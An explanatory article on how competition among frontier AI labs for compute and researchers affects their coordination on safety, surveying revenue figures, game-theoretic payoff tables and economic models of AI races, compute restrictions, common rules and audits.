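# Competition for computing power and researchers among frontier AI labs, and its effect on coordination over safety

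## What frontier labs compete for, and what coordination on safety means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. At the end of 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, which was a separate company called xAI until SpaceX bought it. They compete for customers and for the compute and researchers they need to build models. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Coordination on safety is any arrangement in which these rivals share safety information, test each other's models, adopt common standards or jointly limit how fast they develop AI. Competition may make such arrangements harder to reach and keep, because each one requires a lab to give up something that a competitor could take.

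No clear line separates frontier labs from other AI developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has no formal criteria for including companies in its database *AI companies*, but gives priority to those near the frontier or commercially significant. Chinese developers are close behind. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for cyber tasks in October 2026 came from the Chinese firm Z.ai and was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. An agreement among the American labs alone would leave out competitors who are only months behind.

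### Why a lead of months matters to a lab

Labs earn money by selling access to their models through subscriptions and usage-based fees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of it from business customers who pay by consumption. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion, though Anthropic's accounting is more generous. Google and Meta can also draw on their older businesses.

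Much of this income could disappear quickly. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or end the deal with little or no notice. Yet the company has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab whose model is no longer the best could lose revenue while its bills stay the same. A mild case came in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) linked the slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker for a time relative to OpenAI's, but noted that some people blamed the season.

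A lead may also be self-reinforcing. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. A newer loop involves using AI in the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress, but if better models do speed up work on their successors, a few months' lead could widen.

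There are also good reasons to doubt that a lead will last. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, lists what a first mover can gain: trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early claims on scarce hardware, data and talent. It also acknowledges that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh the first mover's. The labs' history gives this some support, since Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and overtook it in revenue. Even that lead "could be fleeting", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own build-out. If leads change hands this easily, a lab that slows down for a few months may be able to recover. But Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation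 to be harder when the frontrunners are close, because saving a little time can then change who is ahead.

### Why compute and researchers go together

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its public share offering that "the market for compute is intensely competitive", Forlini reported. The world's stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributed most of it to users other than frontier labs. The labs therefore bid against these users as well as each other, and they sometimes buy compute from a rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs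 first.

Researchers are also scarce. A company can order more chips, but people learn to train the largest models mostly by doing it, and only a few labs offer the chance. Compute attracts researchers because testing an idea on a large model takes many chips, so they can get more done where compute is plentiful. Researchers in turn help a lab raise money for compute, because investors have to judge models that do not exist yet, and the people who will build them are among the few things investors can assess in advance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicted that whichever of the two labs went public first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

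Competition for computing power and researchers gives a lab more to lose by being cautious. A lab that delays a model for safety reasons gives up some sales, and it may also lose the staff and funding it would need to catch up. But competition for staff can also encourage caution. Askell and colleagues point out that employees of technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a lab that cuts corners on safety could lose such people to a more careful rival.

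### Four levels of coordination

Developing AI responsibly, as Askell and colleagues define it, includes testing systems for safety and security, assessing their likely effects on society, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. This work takes time and money that could have gone into releasing a product sooner, and each lab mostly decides for itself how much to do. Some labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and which safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most such risk management remains voluntary.

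Coordination begins where one lab's conduct depends on another's. Its forms differ in how much competitive advantage they cost.

Labs give up less by sharing safety findings than by coordinating on safety in other ways. If one lab discovers a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, it loses little by telling the others, and it benefits if the warning prevents an accident at a rival that would have brought suspicion or regulation on the whole industry. The lab gives up more when a finding also reveals how it trains its models.

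Testing each other's models requires bigger concessions. A lab has to give a competitor's staff access to its model, perhaps before release, and accept that they may find embarrassing faults.

Common safety standards delay releases, and the delay burdens some labs more than others. Suppose every lab agrees to run the same tests for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. A lab with weak safeguards waits longer, and a lab with little cash is hurt more by the same delay. Labs therefore have reason to argue over how strict the standard should be, even if they all want one.

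Labs give up the most when they agree to limit their pace, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, for instance by capping the size of training runs. Askell and colleagues stress that companies which agree not to compete on safety can still compete in research and development. This holds when labs share findings or test each other's models, and it largely holds when they adopt common standards. But a limit on pace restricts the research race itself, so the leader would have to stop extending its lead and the followers would have to put off catching up.

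### Race to the bottom and race to the top

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or might. Askell and colleagues describe a company that cuts its safety spending to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then make cuts to regain their places. All of them end up roughly where they would have been had nobody cut, but with riskier systems. In the extreme, the cuts can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that companies with public shareholders have to show progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. More labs now face that pressure. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Anthropic filed to do so in October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

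Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for their makers. The same forces can produce a race to the top, in which competitors put more effort into safety because customers, staff or regulators reward it. This requires those groups to be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can. Much of the harm from an AI accident would also fall on people who never bought the product and so cannot punish its maker by taking their business elsewhere.

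### One game with two sets of numbers

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, includes one that presents the labs' choice as a problem in game theory. Two rival labs each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against misuse or quietly loosen them. If both are strict, both lose some lucrative customers but misuse falls, which is a good result for both. If only one loosens its safeguards, it picks up those customers and gets the best outcome of all, while the strict lab gets the worst.

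Assigning numbers to the outcomes makes the logic exact. Each lab can be careful or race, and a higher number means a better outcome for that lab, all things considered. Each cell lists Lab A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A gets 3*p* on average by being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 by racing, so racing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful gains by racing, so a promise between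 the two would do little to restrain them.

Enforcement does help, because a penalty of more than one point on any lab that races makes care the better choice whatever its rival does. A regulator could impose the penalty, and in some circumstances the rival could too. Suppose that the game repeats, that each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, and that a lab races in every later round once it has seen its rival race. A lab that races first then gains one point now and loses two in every later round, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Racing therefore brings no net gain as long as *d* is at least one third. But this works only if the rival can detect the racing and there are later rounds. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round.

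Now change the 4 to a 2, so that racing against a careful rival is worth less than being careful alongside it.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lab now does best to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Either outcome can therefore last, and which one occurs depends on what the labs expect of each other. If *p* is the probability that A's rival is careful, care brings A 3*p* as before and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so care is better once *p* exceeds one half. Because neither lab wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, the labs need grounds for trust rather than penalties. They get those grounds by seeing what the other is doing, through outside inspectors, published test results or some way to see how large a rival's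 training runs are. The more a lab stands to lose by being careful alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will be careful too. If the payoff from being careful alone falls from 0 to −2, the required probability rises from one half to three quarters.

Visibility may be hard to get. Anthropic has argued that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause may inherit the lead, according to 龙's report on a Chinese financial news site, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. The second point is also a reason to think that the 4 belongs in the table. But Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A racer that could destroy its own business along with everyone else's has less to gain from a careful rival's restraint. The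 economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the size of this shared danger can decide whether firms race or hold back.

Both tables assume that labs prefer mutual care to mutual racing, but labs may not. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, against 59 for two who always play safe. Mutual safety is better for them only if the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent. Labs that put the risk lower than that would prefer mutual racing, and the conflict would be between them and the public. However, a lab's payoff includes more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial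 interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

News coverage tends to use the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives as its reason that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, since a careful lab facing a racer gets 0 in both tables. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals were holding back. The evidence has to show which table describes the labs, because that determines whether they need someone to punish racing or mainly a way to see what the others are doing.

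Several kinds of evidence bear on how competition affects coordination over safety. Economic models show which conditions lead to racing, but they rely on assumptions about payoffs that nobody has measured. In experiments, people and language models compete in simplified races, with stakes far lower than a lab's. Figures on compute and hiring indicate how hard the labs compete. Statements by their leaders and staff indicate what they would accept if others did the same, though they might not follow through. The most direct evidence of behaviour is the record of which commitments labs have kept or dropped and what rivals have done together, but competition is rarely the only possible explanation for it. Competition law also limits what the labs may agree on. Rivals in some older industries have coordinated. American nuclear operators, for example, have a joint institute that inspects their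 plants, but AI companies may or may not share the conditions under which those rivals coordinated.

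## Models of why competing labs spend less on safety

A prisoner's dilemma gives a lab only two choices, to be careful or to race. Theorists have also built models in which a lab chooses how careful to be, and these show how much competition reduces safety and what makes the reduction larger. The simplest of these models assume that each lab chooses its split between speed and safety once and does not change it after seeing what its rivals do.

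### A narrow lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Each lab has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every lab gets a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a lab minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a lab does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

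Suppose that the labs know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second lab by Δ. The second lab can still win, but only if it sets its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

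*s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

If two labs have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. The leader would risk losing if it were more careful. At a safety level of 0.5, for example, the second lab could win with a level just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.25 it gets if the leader wins. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to one in five. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader gives up no safety.

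The leader's caution thus depends on how close the next lab is. Adding labs makes the race more dangerous because it tends to bring the two most capable labs closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is again 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42 per cent with two labs and 67 per cent with five.

Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. In the same example, if no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero with two labs and 60 per cent with five. A lab that does not know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, whereas a lab that knows it is just behind can work out how much to cut to get ahead. This complicates the case for openness in an assurance game, where labs hold back if they can see that others are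 holding back. Published test results can show a rival's precautions, which may reassure a lab, but they can also show that the rival is almost level, which may alarm it.

### Why firms may race for a prize they expect to lose by

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

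When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed. A firm's safety spending benefits it most if it reaches AGI first, which becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. Its spending on speed, meanwhile, lowers more rivals' chances of getting there first. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms no longer expect to gain from AGI but race anyway, expecting to lose. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a disaster whoever causes it, and AGI ends in disaster one time in five. Each of *n* equal firms then expects 80/*n* − 20, which is a gain of 20 with two firms, zero with four, and a loss of 4 with five. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that drops out while the others continue expects to lose 20, because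 it still bears the risk of disaster and has no chance of the prize. In the real model the risk also rises with the number of firms, so it takes fewer firms to turn the expected gain into a loss.

Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article from the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), when asked why such firms would still race: "Because other firms are racing." This could explain why executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using a finance method for timing investments under uncertainty. Its "suicide region" is a set of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money.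 The paper also finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even if the possible disaster is existential.

Neither result means that labs must race whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lab may have reason to hold back if it can watch its rivals and respond. It could not reward their restraint if it had to choose once and for all.

### What restricting compute would do

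In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting each firm's compute always delays AGI, but its effect on how dangerous AGI is on arrival depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms with more resources build safer AGI, so the limit raises the risk. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous, so the limit lowers the risk. The likely reason is that when there are few firms, each expects to gain from AGI and uses part of any extra compute to protect that gain. When there are many, each expects to lose from AGI whoever builds it, so it has less to protect and uses extra compute mainly to get there first.

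A government would have to know which side of the threshold the industry is on before restricting compute to improve safety. The threshold depends on the size of the prize and the harm a disaster would cause, and nobody has measured either. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. That would reduce the risk in the model, but it would also give a few companies more power over the technology, a drawback the model leaves out. The authors also see merit in a cautious public project, because it could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to slow down.

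Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of compute instead of the quantity. In their model, labs buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, and a lab's chance of winning is its share of all labs' total performance. Safety also gets harder as systems become more capable. The model has three parameters: α is how strongly safety responds to compute spent on safety, β is how strongly performance responds to compute spent on performance, and θ is how strongly higher performance reduces safety. For identical labs, raising the price of compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

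Suppose a lab doubles its compute and keeps the same split between safety and performance work. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. Let α and β both be 0.5, so that fourfold compute doubles the output of either kind of work. If θ is 1.5, doubling compute cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by 16 per cent, because the added risk from better performance outweighs the gain in safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent. Whether cheaper compute makes disaster more or less likely therefore depends on θ. There is some evidence that safety improves with compute on particular benchmarks, but this does not settle how hard it would be to keep much more capable systems safe.

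Subsidising a single lab can also backfire. A large enough subsidy stops the other labs from competing and lets the favoured lab be almost perfectly safe, but a smaller one may only intensify the race. When safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the lab that is better at producing performance usually does less harm than subsidising its rival, because it widens the lead and relieves some of the pressure on the leader. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that a large lead makes the leader safer.

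Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious lab is better only in some cases. If one lab thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the first, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the labs differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because that lab is more likely to cut safety when it falls behind. These findings matter to cloud companies that rent compute to labs on favourable terms. Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and accepted each claim if it held in all of them, which falls short of a mathematical proof. They also assumed that the prize stays the same size however capable the winning system is. If better performance is valuable in itself, even a heavily subsidised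 lab would have a reason to spend on performance.

### Three labs and a common rule

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster three competing labs would develop AI than they would under a common rule that limits them all equally. Each lab must divide its compute among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, a lab puts 50 per cent into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

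During this period, the hazard of catastrophe rises with capability. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model and accumulates month by month. Another part comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both parts by adding to what the labs know. A lab that slows its capability research reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

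When all three labs race at full speed, they have a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If all of them took one month longer, that chance would rise to about 27 per cent, a relative increase of just over 8 per cent. If only one lab took the extra month, the relative increase would be a third as large, about 2.75 per cent, because its models account for only a third of the hazard. The delay would also reduce that lab's expected payoff by about 2.5 per cent, because a rival would be more likely to win the commercial prize, and by a further 0.25 per cent because its earnings would come later. These losses cancel the gain from greater safety, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

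If a common rule delays all the labs equally, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. A month of delay then causes a loss of 0.25 per cent and brings a benefit of over 8 per cent. The labs would jointly choose to extend the delay until the benefit of another month fell to 0.25 per cent.

| Gan's scenarios | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
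| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to halting capability research. Progress continues mainly because the labs' compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. If the labs could agree to only a one-year delay, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. A delay of about three years would cut it to 12 per cent, achieving most of the reduction from the full delay of more than four years.

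In Gan's table, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more labs mean more risk. All three models assume that getting ahead brings a large reward, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

In Gan's model, labs race because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the part of its hazard that falls on the others. How much each cause contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard is three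 times as responsive to any reward for speed as a lab that counts all of it.

Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. The share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The distinction matters for policy because making the prize less dependent on speed would weaken the contest, while liability for harm to others would make labs take more of the hazard into account.

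### One lab's restraint, audits and open publication

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share on its own, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about 27 per cent as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three. The cautious lab can remove only its own part of the hazard, and its rivals are still racing each other. An unenforced joint promise would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. Near the point where all labs race equally, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, and speed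 up if the prize is small.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord does not slow the race in the model. It does not limit capability research, so a lab that complies gains as much from a head start as before.

Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. When Gan requires every lab in the model to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, five times the original share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. It would fall to 4.1 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on research. The difference is so large partly because the labs respond to the safety requirement by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. Real labs could hardly do that, since they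 need the revenue to pay for their chips. Gan's labs ignore this revenue when they choose how fast to go, so the model probably overstates how much of the benefit racing would cancel. The finding that the accord leaves the incentive to race in place does not depend on this. An audit that could hold back a release would affect speed, but the accord sets no penalties.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone having to enforce it. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would speed up every lab's models. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

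Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests the opposite. In it, labs with equal capabilities take no precautions, because they can still pull ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's model, the share spent on safety is fixed and labs share every advance immediately, so none can pull ahead. Publishing capability findings would therefore be a dangerous way to slow a race in which labs can secretly cut safety.

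### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, while the 69 months under a common rule was calculated from the model. The exercise does show that impatience and ignored hazard alone could not make labs race this fast when the danger is so great.

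The calibration fails for some inputs, because no strength of contest makes labs settle on putting 50 per cent of their compute into research. This happens if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if a year's pause for safety work would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent (Gan assumes 40). It also happens if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because the labs' impatience and the hazard they ignore are then enough to push research past half of compute. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, which would make the risk higher. Labs can still race when the calibration fails. With the contest held at its original strength, a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months makes them put 95 per cent of their compute into research.

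### Whether labs would race all the way to the bottom

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because they all have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out of the race, or enforce an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing safety research. The argument has some force, because a lab whose AI will almost certainly cause a disaster gains little from winning and would do better to let a more careful rival win.

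But a lab may not have a more careful rival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, labs with equal capabilities and any enmity between them take no safety precautions. Neither can improve matters alone, because a more careful lab would lose to one that takes none. Exact equality is unlikely, so a better test is how often safety comes close to zero. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety level is below 0.1 in about 10 per cent of races between two labs and 23 per cent of races between five. Very low safety is therefore not the usual outcome in this example, as Ord argues, but it is far from rare, and the average risk of disaster is alarming, at 42 per cent with two labs and 67 per cent with five. Gan's model cannot be used to test this claim directly because it fixes the share of compute that goes to safety.

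Ord's alternatives are better for everyone, but labs would be tempted to cheat. Suppose two equal labs with an enmity of 0.5 toss a coin, and the winner develops AI with complete safety while the other stands aside. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0.5, so each expects 0.75 before the toss, compared with 0 if they race. But after the toss, the loser could re-enter with a safety level just below 1, win the race and get almost 1 instead of 0.5. In a one-off race, only outside enforcement would prevent the loser from doing this.

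Sharing the prize reduces this temptation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every lab to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a lab, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the labs value donated money at 60 per cent of money they keep, a pledge of about 87 per cent of the prize is enough to make the leader completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65, because it is now certain to collect a prize it would probably have destroyed, and this outweighs the value it loses by donating. The second lab gains as well. The weak point is enforcement, since Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much wealth might also have the power to obstruct the courts.

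## Models of when rival labs would slow down together

Real labs watch each other and change their plans. Models with a fixed split between speed and safety leave this out. In models that include it, labs sometimes slow down together without a regulator, but only if they have time to respond to each other and think the danger is large enough.

### A near prize leaves no time to retaliate

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, a lab either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. Labs share some income every round, and the first to finish the last round wins a large prize. A lab that always skips precautions loses everything with probability *p*. Some labs are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round. In a simulated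 population of 100 labs, higher-earning strategies spread by imitation.

If the prize is near, it outweighs all other payoffs. Two safe labs expect half of it each. Two unsafe labs also expect half each, and they get it *s* times as fast, but only if they avoid disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when *p*, the risk of disaster, is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe labs prevail, however, only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe lab that avoids disaster wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which adds up to three times what a safe lab wins, since it gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If skipping precautions makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, mutual safety is better once the risk exceeds 33 per cent, but safe labs prevail only once it exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, labs race even though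 they would all be better off if they were all safe.

Reciprocity does not narrow this gap. A reciprocating lab falls behind in the first round. It then moves as fast as its rival but never catches up, so it loses the prize.

If the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more, and an unsafe lab gains on a reciprocating rival in only one round out of thousands. In Han and colleagues' example, labs share an income of 4 per round and pay 1 for precautions. If nobody detects unsafe work, their formulas imply that labs which are always safe prevail only when the risk of disaster exceeds 64 per cent, while reciprocating labs prevail above 25 per cent. The second figure is too low, because the formulas leave out the risk a reciprocating lab runs while it copies an unsafe rival. Including that risk would raise the figure to 50 per cent. Labs also benefit from all being safe once the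 risk exceeds 50 per cent, so reciprocity would still keep them safe whenever they all gained from it.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the prize is distant, but they measure welfare by the labs' average payoff, which ignores harm to the public. This objection applies less to their result on the number of labs. When more labs compete for a near prize, they race against their own interests over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe lab is enough to take the prize from all the others.

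### How far labs go when stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two labs that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A lab that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival improves. The risk of a disaster, which would end both labs' profits, depends on the most advanced model and stays the same or rises as that model improves. This risk comes from building stronger models, not from using existing ones, so it disappears once both labs have stopped. In an August 2026 revision, they defend the assumption that stopping is final by pointing out that a lab might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure.

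Suppose first that each lab sees at once when the other stops. The labs then never go past the point where the hazard equals the rate at which a lab could increase its profits by continuing while its rival stood still. Beyond that point, a lab whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either lab can stop there knowing that the other will see it and follow. The same argument works for more than two labs, since each one that stops leaves fewer that still need to be induced to stop. The leading lab also goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never left the starting point.

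The ceiling may be far from safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows steadily. If the labs split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 22 per cent. If a lead also wins market share, the ceiling can rise to 0.8, and the chance of a disaster before they stop is 78 per cent. Even if they stop at the floor, it is 44 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that labs can watch each other perfectly, stop voluntarily and still take an enormous risk.

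### What slow detection and distrust do

A lab that stops first is worse off until its rival notices, because the rival's continued progress cuts into the first lab's profits and prolongs the danger. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is constant and so high that both labs would like to stop immediately. If a unit of time is a year, stopping together is worth 10 times a lab's current annual profit, racing forever about 1.2 times, and stopping alone while the rival never stops about 0.7 times.

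If a lab takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, neither lab gains by stopping first. Both may then race until disaster strikes, or they may stop together if each expects the other to. With faster detection, the labs always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to go first. While they wait, they overshoot the ceiling by an amount proportional to the detection delay. The 15-year limit is generous, partly because this example has a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. At the lowest hazard that would make these labs want to stop, the limit is still 5 years, so slow detection alone is unlikely to prevent labs like these from stopping.

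Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each lab thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a perfectly sane lab that thought the danger was small would behave in the same way. The outcome depends on how likely each lab thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- With low trust, both labs race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects.
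- With high trust, a lab would stop first rather than race forever, so two willing labs are unlikely to keep racing. If the odds that a rival is willing are three times the minimum for this zone, the chance that two willing labs race forever is at most one in nine.

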